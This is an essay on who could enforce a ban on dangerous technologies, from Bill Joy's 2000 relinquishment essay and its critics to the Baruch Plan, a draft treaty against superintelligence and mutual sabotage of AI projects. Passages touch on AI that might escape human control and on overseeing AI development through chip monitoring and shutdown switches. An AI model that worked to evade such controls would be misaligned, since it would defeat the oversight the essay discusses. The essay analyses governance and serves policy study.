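# Who would enforce a ban on advanced technology, and how to stop those in power from cheating on it

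## The call to give up dangerous technologies and the objection to it

Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology, or of the knowledge that leads to it, because people judge it too dangerous. The idea reached a wide public in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy wanted humanity to stop certain lines of research before they led to its extinction. His critics asked who would make everyone stop. They mostly did not address the harder problem that a government or agency with the power to impose such a ban also has the power to break it in secret, and may well have a motive to do so.

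Joy had unusual standing to make the case. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, and programmers knew him as a key designer of the Berkeley version of Unix. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, added that Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, and described him as worried about whether humanity would have a future.

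### Why Joy wanted to stop the research itself

He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms) and robotics, by which he meant above all machines more intelligent than people. He thought the nearest danger was a deliberately engineered plague. Molecule-sized machines that copy themselves would come later, followed by robots that people would either depend on completely or lose to in competition for land, energy and food.

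An attacker would need much less to use these technologies than to build a nuclear weapon. A bomb takes uranium or plutonium, which must be mined and refined in large plants. Virginia Postrel, who attacked the essay in Reason's *Joy, to the World*, quoted the sentence on which much of it rests: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Joy feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and since organisms and replicating machines copy themselves, one release might be enough. *Weapons and Hope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, drew the same contrast between nuclear weapons, which were "big bombs possessed by big countries", and the new ones, which could be microscopically small and within reach of terrorist groups.

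Joy considered letting the research continue while building defences alongside it, but he rejected the idea. Some nanotechnologists had imagined an "active shield", a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but he thought it could malfunction and attack the living things around it. More generally, he doubted that anyone could build adequate defences in time, and he expected the work on them to create hazards at least as bad as the original ones. He concluded that the research had to stop, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", and that it had to stop early because ideas can be copied freely and nobody can take them back.

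### What he said about enforcement

Joy wrote much more about the danger than about policing it, but he did call for "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". He expected strong resistance to the resulting loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct modeled on the Hippocratic oath, to refuse forbidden work, and to blow the whistle on it even if they would suffer greatly for it.

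Verification means finding out whether a party obeys the ban, and enforcement means making it obey. Inspectors can discover a forbidden laboratory without any government acting on the discovery, and a powerful state can punish a suspect without good evidence that a laboratory exists. Joy's essay is mainly about verification, and he tended to conflate the two.

He did see that verification would be hard, because genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide neatly into military and commercial work. Technologies with both harmful and legitimate uses are called dual-use, and forbidden work on them can look like permitted work. A routine biotechnology laboratory that makes human insulin may have most of what it takes to make a pathogen. An inspector would see the same equipment either way, and would have to judge what the people there intend to do with it.

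The code of conduct would rely on refusal to take part and on whistleblowing, and refusal is much the weaker of the two. It only stops a programme if nearly every competent person refuses, since whoever runs the programme can hire the rest. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, singled out this part of the plan and thought that individual refusal by scientists of good conscience looked weak next to the threat Joy described. One whistleblower, by contrast, may be enough, provided somebody outside can hear and act.

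In the essay, Joy wrote approvingly of the proposal, made after the Second World War, for a United Nations monopoly on nuclear weapons research. The futurist Jamais Cascio debated him the month the essay appeared. Cascio (2004) recalled in *Open the Future* that Joy argued for a top-down international regime, with explicit parallels to the control of nuclear technology. So Joy had an international body in mind, but he didn't say what force it would command or what it would do if a large country refused to comply.

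Anyone who proposes a ban like Joy's should therefore explain who would enforce it, how the enforcer would find violations, and who would check the enforcer. Solving one of these problems well can make another worse. An agency with access to every laboratory in the world would be very good at finding violations, but it would also learn more about the forbidden technology than anyone else.

### Postrel and More: the ban cannot work

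Postrel accepted Joy's description of the danger and used it to argue against his remedy. If the forbidden work needs only knowledge and cheap equipment, she wrote in Reason, inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and mountain hideaway. Only a few dozen physicists mattered in the 1930s, but Joy's regime would have to cover six billion potential developers. American authorities at the time could not even find a man suspected of bombing an abortion clinic, who was hiding in the hills of North Carolina. The easier a weapon is to make, then, the more intrusive the policing has to be. This argument is strong for biology as Joy described it. It is weaker for a technology that still needs scarce machines or materials, because inspectors can watch those instead of every garage.

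Postrel also objected to Joy's claim that if humanity could agree, as a species, on what it wanted and where it was headed, it might understand what to relinquish. She answered that six billion people with their own purposes do not agree on such things, and that Joy was picturing the world as a small technological elite whose members would get together and settle the matter. Many people would also have good reasons to defect. She expected China and India to invest heavily in nanotechnology for the material plenty it promised, and rich eccentrics to pay for biotechnology that might cure someone they loved. She thought the history of the atomic bomb supported her argument, because Joy conceded that Stalin would never have accepted a United Nations monopoly but, in her reading, did not face what followed from that.

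I think she asks for more agreement than a ban strictly needs.

Laws bind many people who never consented to them, and a few officials can commit a whole population to a treaty. But a ban without general consent has to rely on force, and the next critic focused on that.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), by the philosopher Max More, put the chance of a successful global relinquishment at practically zero. He wrote it for the Extropy Institute, a group that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. Nuclear weapons had spread although they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that are far easier to conceal. He therefore considered a voluntary ban a utopian fantasy, and thought coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He reminded Joy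 that earlier rulers had burned books, outlawed dangerous reading and put science under state control to limit knowledge.

More also held that a partial ban is worse than none, because it disarms responsible people and leaves the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore concluded, contrary to Joy, that open societies should speed up and get the defensive knowledge first. He likened Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might win an infinite reward. Relinquishment would be a similar bet if a ban greatly lowered the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice. But More argued that a ban would barely change the odds and would harm billions of people who might otherwise escape disease and early death.

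The nuclear example does not fully support his claim of "practically zero". More than fifty years after Hiroshima, fewer than ten states had the bomb, which falls short of a perfect ban but is a fair success by most other standards. That success offers Joy little comfort, however, because by his own account it owed much to the scarcity of uranium and plutonium.

### Kurzweil's narrower ban

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) argued against Joy in *Promise and Peril*, though he shared most of Joy's fears and had helped to inspire them. He often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were technically impossible. He wrote that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology to give up.

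Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to renounce all technology. Joy, on Kurzweil's reading, wanted to give up broad fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought both positions untenable. He argued that nanotechnology was the end point of a general trend towards smaller devices, pursued through many separate efforts with different goals, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He also argued that abandoning a broad field would be economically ruinous for whoever did it, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

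Kurzweil's alternative was fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only specific dangerous designs or uses while the wider field continues. The Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, proposed one example, a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to develop physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment. Another example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server each time it replicates. The server can withhold the instructions, so a machine that escapes cannot multiply. Living cells carry their own instructions in their DNA, so Kurzweil thought the method impossible in biology, at least until nanotechnology could replace the DNA.

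This narrower ban gives up far less than Joy's version, since the medicines and the industry survive, but it is not obviously easier to verify. An inspector enforcing a ban on all nanotechnology only has to establish that a laboratory is doing nanotechnology, while one enforcing a ban on a single class of replicator has to understand the designs in detail. A developer who wants to cheat can work openly on a permitted machine that is a few steps away from a forbidden one. More, who had welcomed the fine-grained idea in his Extropy Institute essay some months earlier, had already noted that the less cautious and less benevolent developers would refuse even this.

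Kurzweil wanted to supplement professional ethics with regulators, technical "immune" responses to each new threat, and computer-assisted police surveillance. He cited computer viruses as evidence that such a mixture can work, estimating that the damage they do is much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He anticipated the reply that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and said that a lethal threat would prompt a much stronger response. That may be true, but defenders against computer viruses learn from the first infections and repair the damage afterwards, and Joy was worried about cases where the first outbreak is already too large to repair.

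In the broadcast architecture, whoever runs the server decides which machines may replicate, and can presumably make an exception for their own. Kurzweil rightly treated the architecture as a safety device, but did not discuss who should control the server.

Brown and Duguid looked instead to pressure from regulators, protesters and consumers. Joy saw a world with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but they thought he had missed existing restraints because he was looking only at the technology. Their best example was genetically modified food. The industry had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but European regulators, Indian protesters and wary consumers soon forced it to retreat. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces of it turned up where they should not have been. No world authority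 ordered any of this. However, these pressures work on companies that sell to the public, whereas a secret laboratory has no customers to lose and a military one does not need to make a profit.

### The missing objection: cheating by those in power

The early critics mostly imagined that an outsider would break the ban, such as Stalin, Saddam Hussein's Iraq, a terrorist cell or a millionaire afraid of death. They said much less about the governments that would write the rules and supply the inspectors. Postrel came close to addressing them when she observed in Reason that weapons are not hard to hide when their owners control the territory. Her example was Baghdad, but the point applies equally to Washington or Moscow, and more so to a state that helps run the inspections. Kurzweil mentioned that American intelligence agencies were already automatically scanning telephone conversations for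 particular words, but he treated this as a privacy question and did not ask what else such agencies might do under the same secrecy. More argued two grounds for rejecting relinquishment and named a third, authoritarian control, which he left for a separate reply.

Cascio came closest to stating the objection outright, four years after the essay. He argued that well-meaning attempts to control powerful technologies push them into the hands of "secretive government agencies", political movements and global corporations, few of which have shown much willingness to act for the good of everyone. His examples were the National Security Agency, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the company Monsanto. He pointed to hidden bioweapons laboratories that defied treaties, and he objected to any scheme that would restrict transformative technologies to "a power elite". He also argued that no nation would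 risk falling behind its rivals, whatever it had signed, because an opponent with a decisive lead looked more dangerous than the technology did.

This is essentially the objection that a ban binds everyone except the people who impose it. But Cascio only asserted it in a few sentences before proposing his own remedy, which was to publish the research so that millions of people could look for flaws and prepare defences. He compared this to open-source software, where many readers find more mistakes than a closed team, and he thought cheating would be harder if anyone could check a working system against public archives. He granted that terrorists and dictators would also use the published knowledge, but said they were already getting hold of it.

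That is a large concession for anyone who accepts Joy's premise that a single successful attack could be fatal. The remedy also does little against the cheats Cascio had complained of. Public archives let outsiders check only the systems they can obtain, and a secretive agency can read everything the world publishes while publishing nothing itself.

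## Who could enforce a ban

The international body Joy had in mind is one of several possible enforcers. Any enforcer would need the authority to forbid the work, enough reach to find those who continue it, and the means to punish them. The table compares the main candidates.

| Enforcer | Powers it needs | Whom it can punish | Whom it cannot | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists bound by an oath | Control over who may practise | Members who value their standing | Anyone who never swore, or whose employer protects them | Other scientists |
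| A national government | Laws, police, courts, export licences | Companies and people on its territory | Foreign states, and its own secret services if it prefers not to look | Courts, legislature, press |
| One dominant state | Military or industrial superiority over all others | Nearly every other state | Itself | Only its own institutions |
| A world authority | Ownership or inspection of dangerous plants, with force behind it | Weak and middling states | A great power that resists | The states that fund and staff it |
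| A treaty between great powers | Mutual inspection and joint sanctions | Private developers and third states | The great powers, short of war or the end of the treaty | Each great power watches the other |
| Rivals who sabotage each other | Spies, and the means to wreck a project | Any project they can find and damage | Hidden or well-defended projects | Fear of retaliation |

### Scientists bound by an oath

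An oath is easy to introduce and needs no police, but it is weak because nobody enforces it. Doctors who break theirs can lose their licence, and the state stops unlicensed people from practising. Programmers don't need a licence to write software. To give their oath the same force, a government would have to introduce a licence and enforce it.

The physicist Leo Szilard tried voluntary restraint in early 1939, when he asked colleagues in America and France not to publish their results on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published that spring, and the attempt collapsed. Molecular biologists did better in 1974. Paul Berg and others called for a pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), and laboratories working in the open seem to have kept to it until a conference at Asilomar in California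 agreed on rules in February 1975. But the field was small and the pause was short. The American government also soon attached safety rules to its research grants, but a military laboratory doesn't depend on such grants.

### National governments

Governments can do much more, at least at home. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviewed many past bans and found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. A government can be that single point within its borders. Sandberg also thought that research and commerce are easier to stop than the technology itself, because most researchers work openly for organisations that want funding and obey the law.

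A government can often enforce a ban through someone other than the offender. In 2006 the US Congress barred banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Some gamblers got around this, but no large American market developed. Export controls on encryption worked poorly in the 1990s because code crosses borders too easily. When Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, private donors and states paid for it instead. Sandberg found no ban that completely prevented the activity it prohibited.

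In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the company concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back for 18 days. The department could stop a leading AI product worldwide with a single letter because the company that made it was American.

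Rasser objects that the government had no standard process for judging the risk, and he wants Congress to create an agency with defined powers. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* adds that no specific statute limits what the executive may do to an AI company.

A ban on research would face more trouble in American courts. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers the algorithms behind a model, though not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They regard a scheme for classifying AI research as a classic "prior restraint", an order blocking speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow. Congress may also struggle to pass a strong law. After the elections of November 2026, Wiblin noted in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI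 disaster* that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The companies' own promises are no substitute for a law. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord six of them signed at the White House in September 2026 is not legally binding.

Even a perfectly enforced national ban applies only within that country's borders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A government is also unlikely to send police into its own defence ministry, especially when the ministry is doing forbidden work on the government's orders.

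### One dominant state

A sufficiently powerful state could impose the ban on everyone else. The United States came close to that position between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at the time that it should use its monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, threatening war if necessary. The United States never tried this, and it was less dominant than it looked, because it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and the Soviet Union had a very large army in eastern Europe.

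A further difficulty with AI is that the enforcer would first have to build the technology it means to forbid, or something close to it. Everyone else would have to hope that it did so safely and then stopped. The Center for AI Safety's director Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang mention two versions of the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and reject both. In one, a state builds superintelligence before anyone else and uses it to secure a monopoly on power. In the other, someone, possibly not a state, uses advanced AI to destroy the world's AI chips so that nobody can build anything worse.

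### A world authority: the plans of 1946

The most serious attempt to design a world enforcer came in 1946, when the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its under-secretary, for a policy on the international control of atomic energy. A panel of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, did most of the work. Its most influential member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

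The panel decided that a treaty outlawing the bomb, with inspectors to catch cheats, would not work on its own. Countries would still build their own nuclear power plants, which would take them most of the way to a weapon, so inspectors would have to judge the countries' intentions. The panel also doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could keep only activities that the report classed as safe, such as research with small reactors. This dealt with the dual-use problem, because a national plant for enriching uranium would itself be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, so it would know what to look for.

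A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The panel could not prevent that, so it wanted the plants spread among many countries. A seizure would then warn the other countries and leave them with comparable plants.

The report said little about punishing a violator. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan at the United Nations, thought this was a serious gap, and on 14 June 1946 he called for swift and certain punishment. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the UN body that can order sanctions or the use of force, can veto its decisions. Baruch wanted to stop them from using the veto to block punishment for atomic violations: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

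Acheson thought the demand would ensure a Soviet refusal and add nothing, because nobody could punish a great power without a war.

Baruch's plan also required countries to first agree on the system of control, put it into effective operation and set the punishments for violations. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

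Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with a ban first and international controls afterwards. His convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy their existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each state would punish violations under its own law, committees would work out the international controls later, and the veto would stay.

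In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because it needed Soviet consent. Both governments had kept working on atomic bombs. The Americans tested two at Bikini Atoll in July, and Soviet scientists were secretly building one with the help of spies at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949.

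### Why the order of disarmament mattered so much

If both governments had accepted the order of steps the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would first have opened its territory, handed its uranium to the Authority and given up its chance of building a bomb in secret. Washington would then have had to surrender its own bombs, but no other state could have forced it to. It might have kept its word, but the Soviet government had no way to ensure that, and had good reason to refuse the plan from the start if it expected to be cheated.

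The Soviet sequence shifted the risk to the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs and then waited to see whether Moscow ever let inspectors in. They would still have had the factories and expertise to build more, but during the wait they would have had much less to threaten anyone with.

This is the problem of the privileged enforcer. Until the last step, the United States would have imposed on others a ban it did not yet obey, and its bombs would have been a large part of the force behind Baruch's punishments. An enforcer that disarms first may lose the power to enforce the ban, but if it waits until last, everyone else has to trust it.

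In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the prohibition of atomic weapons and the controls take effect at the same time. This would have been hard to do, because a country can dismantle a handful of bombs in weeks, while a worldwide inspectorate takes years to build. The two superpowers had an easier task in their later treaties because both had large arsenals and could cut them in parallel, which isn't possible when only one party has the weapon.

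### Hughes's regulator and its missing police

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), the sociologist James Hughes responded to Joy by proposing a milder version of the world authority. He accepted that the dangers were real but thought that states would never agree to give up such useful technologies. A ban would also hinder defence, since developing a smallpox vaccine requires working on smallpox. He wanted international agencies to let beneficial work continue, verify that governments followed the rules, and impose "compelling sanctions" on those that did not. He considered codes of ethics and national export controls useful mainly for buying time.

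His own survey of arms control gives little reason to expect such an agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate. Neither Washington nor Moscow would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections in their treaties on strategic weapons. The UN had deployed more than 100,000 peacekeeping personnel but still could not force its way into Darfur, where the Sudanese government was obstructing an investigation of genocide. Its member states had refused to give it a permanent force to enforce world law.

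In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it remained a party to the convention. Hughes mistakenly writes that it withdrew. The correct version is a more useful example, because it shows that a powerful state can belong to a ban and still help to keep inspectors out.

Hughes's argument against a ban also counts against the regulation he proposes instead. If states will not accept a body strong enough to enforce a ban, it is hard to see why they would accept one strong enough to enforce regulation. Like Kurzweil's fine-grained ban, regulation would arguably be harder to police than a complete ban. Its one advantage is that governments keep the benefits of the technology, so they have less to lose by joining and may be more willing to let inspectors in.

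In 2026 the prospects for a world authority over AI were still poor. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, the American president's science adviser told the Security Council that his government rejected any centralised international control of AI. Twenty countries and the European Union signed a call for AI to stay under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States and China did not.

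Smaller countries can also use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for the EU and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only AI companies that pass safety tests and independent audits. Like the public pressure Brown and Duguid described, this could influence companies but not a military project.

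### A treaty between great powers

The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that neither the oath nor the treaty Joy proposed would work for AI. He thought an oath would leave the work to people who refused to swear it, and a treaty would be practically impossible to verify because AI research needs no uranium or special plant. Any government that cheated might gain a great military advantage, so each would suspect the others. He wanted the American government to fund research into safe AI so that it would arrive before dangerous AI.

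McGinnis's objection about verification applies less to today's frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. Scher and colleagues note that these systems take thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. But they also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and McGinnis's objection would gradually become stronger again. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Koonin (2026), writing for the Hoover Institution, still holds that the verification problem makes enforcement fundamentally different from earlier controls on dual-use technology.

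Some international lawyers are more hopeful. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) called in September for urgent legal work between states. Two months later, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argued that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

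If they are right about the incentives, punishment matters less, because a government that understood its own interest would not want to cheat. But a single leader who believes his side can win the race and control the result could still cheat. An audit might well expose him, and then somebody would have to respond. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* also warns that neither the United States nor China has yet built a mature system for governing frontier AI at home.

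### Why powerful violators escape punishment

Baruch failed to abolish the veto, which still protects the five permanent members of the Security Council. Under the UN Charter, a member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote when the Council decides on sanctions or force. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling against it for mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a demand that it withdraw its troops from Ukraine.

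A permanent member of the Security Council can also use its veto to protect a friendly country. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week under Resolution 1718, but North Korea went on to test five more bombs. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had been monitoring the sanctions.

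North Korea could leave because arms treaties usually let members withdraw. The non-proliferation treaty allows this on three months' notice if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and suffered no formal penalty.

When a great power cheats on a ban, the remedy is often to end the ban. The United States concluded that Russia had deployed a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it. After years of complaints and sanctions, the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Russia lost the benefit of American restraint, but both countries were then free to build the missiles.

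Tougher penalties may not solve this. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, which models the incentives of AI developers, treats joining a scheme and obeying it as separate decisions, and shows that a larger fine discourages cheating but may also discourage joining. States face the same decisions, and the most powerful ones can most easily stay out, so they might never sign a treaty that could actually punish them.

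### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues had to account for this in their model treaty against building superintelligence, published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. No government has adopted the treaty, and they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. It would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and AI training above a fixed amount of computation, and it would put large groups of AI chips under monitoring.

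Any state could join, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would handle daily business, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

The arrangement looks formidable against a smaller country or a rogue company. The two governments can cut off its supply of chips, freeze its assets, refuse its officials visas and ask the Security Council to act. A resolution would have a good chance of passing with both of them in favour. If that fails, members may sabotage the project or bomb it.

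This enforcement system is much weaker against the United States and China, the two governments that run it. A country that suspects a secret data centre may request a challenge inspection, but the Council has to approve it by consensus. As the rules stand, either government could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The same consensus rule seems to apply when the Council decides whether a member has broken the agreement. Baruch tried to take the veto away from accused countries, but this draft gives it back to the two most able to cheat. Giving them a veto is sensible because neither would sign without one, but it means that the Council cannot deter them from cheating.

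Article XII is meant to fill the gap. A member with credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions" without a prior vote. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. They must be proportionate and normally a last resort. The attacker must publish its reasons, must not annex territory or try to change the regime, and must stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but this also requires consensus, so an attacker with a seat could probably block a finding against itself.

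The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. A government that has just lost a data centre to American or Chinese missiles will respond according to its fears and domestic politics, and it may give little weight to a clause in a treaty it is already accused of breaking. The legal basis is also open to challenge. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when there is an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI system is one.

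Precedents for enforcement by sabotage or force include the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Every target was a much weaker state without nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what anyone would dare to do to the United States or China.

The draft handles the order of disarmament better than the Baruch Plan did. All members get the same 120 days to find their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites, so neither great power has to go first. But existing AI models may stay in use, with limits on further training, so whoever has the best models at signing keeps them for now.

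The rules for leaving are also strict. A member must give a year's notice and, before it goes, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still face Protective Actions afterwards. This improves on the clause that North Korea used, at least for countries that others can coerce. If a great power refuses to comply, the only sanction is again Article XII. Scher and colleagues suggest an alternative in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either side can permanently shut down the other's. Each could then punish the other without using missiles, but the switches would work only on clusters that the owner had declared.

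The United States and China would enforce the agreement with powers that the other members lack. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any medium-sized training run in a member country. The two governments would receive all the information that the technical body collects, and they could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. If they agreed to cheat together, nobody else in the system could stop them.

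### Rivals who sabotage each other

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the threat that Article XII leaves for last. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each great power watches the others' AI projects and threatens to wreck any that might give its owner decisive superiority or escape human control. The attacks could begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres. This threat deters each power from starting such a project. They present MAIM as a situation that may soon exist anyway, and say they are not advocating attacks.

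Enforcement by spying and sabotage has one clear advantage over the other candidates because it applies to great powers. Nobody has to win a vote or prove a case in court, and no veto protects the violator. Neither of two equal powers is a privileged enforcer, since each can do the same things to the other. But countries that can't spy or sabotage on the necessary scale have no say.

The arrangement is stable only under conditions that may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Seeing enough is difficult. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data centre training a dangerous system can look much like one training a harmless system. A government that guesses wrong will either miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

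Sabotage may also delay a program for less time than its planners hope. Iran rebuilt after Stuxnet, and about fifteen years later Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. North Korea, another target of American cyber sabotage, kept testing nuclear weapons.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up, but notes the danger of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of a missile strike, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A government that meant to cheat would have a strong reason to make its projects this resistant. It could put its computers deep underground, spend heavily on network security, and plausibly claim that it was protecting them from thieves.

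## Why those who impose a ban may break it

No enforcer would catch everyone who broke a ban, and some of Joy's critics thought a single successful evader could defeat it. Ralph Merkle, who designed the broadcast architecture, made this argument in an interview excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He said that relinquishment is "not effective at all" unless it succeeds completely, because even if it is 99.99 per cent effective, the 0.01 per cent who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology.

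### Reynolds and the perfect ban

Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, worked this argument out in more detail in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He thought a ban on nanotechnology would face four "insuperable" problems: definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection.

Every definition of the banned technology covers too little or too much. Suppose a government bans only assemblers, the bacterium-sized machines that would build products atom by atom. Much research that leads directly to assemblers then stays legal, and developers do the last steps in secret. A ban wide enough to cover that research would also cover precision chip-making and much of biotechnology.

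Concealment was easy because researchers mostly used computers and two kinds of microscope, which were inexpensive and which laboratories often built themselves. Unlike a nuclear weapons programme, their work produced no telltale signs. Reynolds expected such signs to appear as the field matured, but he thought a ban would be too late by then. In the meantime, officials would have to approve in advance any research near the border of what was banned. The paperwork would slow down honest researchers but do little to stop those working in secret.

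He thought the biggest problem was the need for perfection. A ban had to be "both universal and perfect to be any good". If it stopped 99.999 per cent of the research but missed a few underground projects backed by rogue states, those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology, and everyone else would lack the means to develop countermeasures.

Reynolds was thinking of rogue states, but at least two of his problems get worse if the cheat helped to write the ban. A government at the negotiating table can push for a definition that leaves its own project just outside. It can also make sure that the officials who approve research never hear of certain laboratories. (He went on to consider a policy of keeping the technology inside secret military programmes, where the government would not need to cheat at all.)

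There is some reason to doubt the percentages, and an imperfect ban can be well worth having. In a field of 100,000 researchers, 0.01 per cent is ten people and 0.001 per cent is one. Ten people in hiding may make no progress on a technology that takes thousands of specialists and costly machines. Even if they eventually succeed, the ban may have given everyone else decades to prepare. And if every project carries its own small risk of a fatal accident, cutting a thousand projects to one removes most of the risk.

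Unlike a small group in hiding, a large state can employ thousands of specialists at a secure site for twenty years. It would then hardly matter that they were a tiny fraction of the world's researchers. The argument that a ban must be enforced perfectly to work is therefore much stronger for governments than for private evaders, where it is fairly weak.

The better a ban works, the more there is to gain by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that military advantage is always relative, and that if a technology improves gradually, rivals with their own projects can keep up with the leader. A ban removes those rivals. One more secret programme adds little when twenty countries have the technology, but if the other nineteen have given it up, along with their defences against it, the same programme might give its owner a monopoly.

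### When cheating pays

A simple model makes the temptation easier to see. Let G be what a party gains if it cheats and nobody finds out, L what it loses if somebody catches it, and p the probability that somebody does. Cheating then brings, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL

and it pays whenever (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Rearranged, this means that the threat of punishment deters a party only if p is above G/(G + L). The German mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state under an arms control treaty (Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*).

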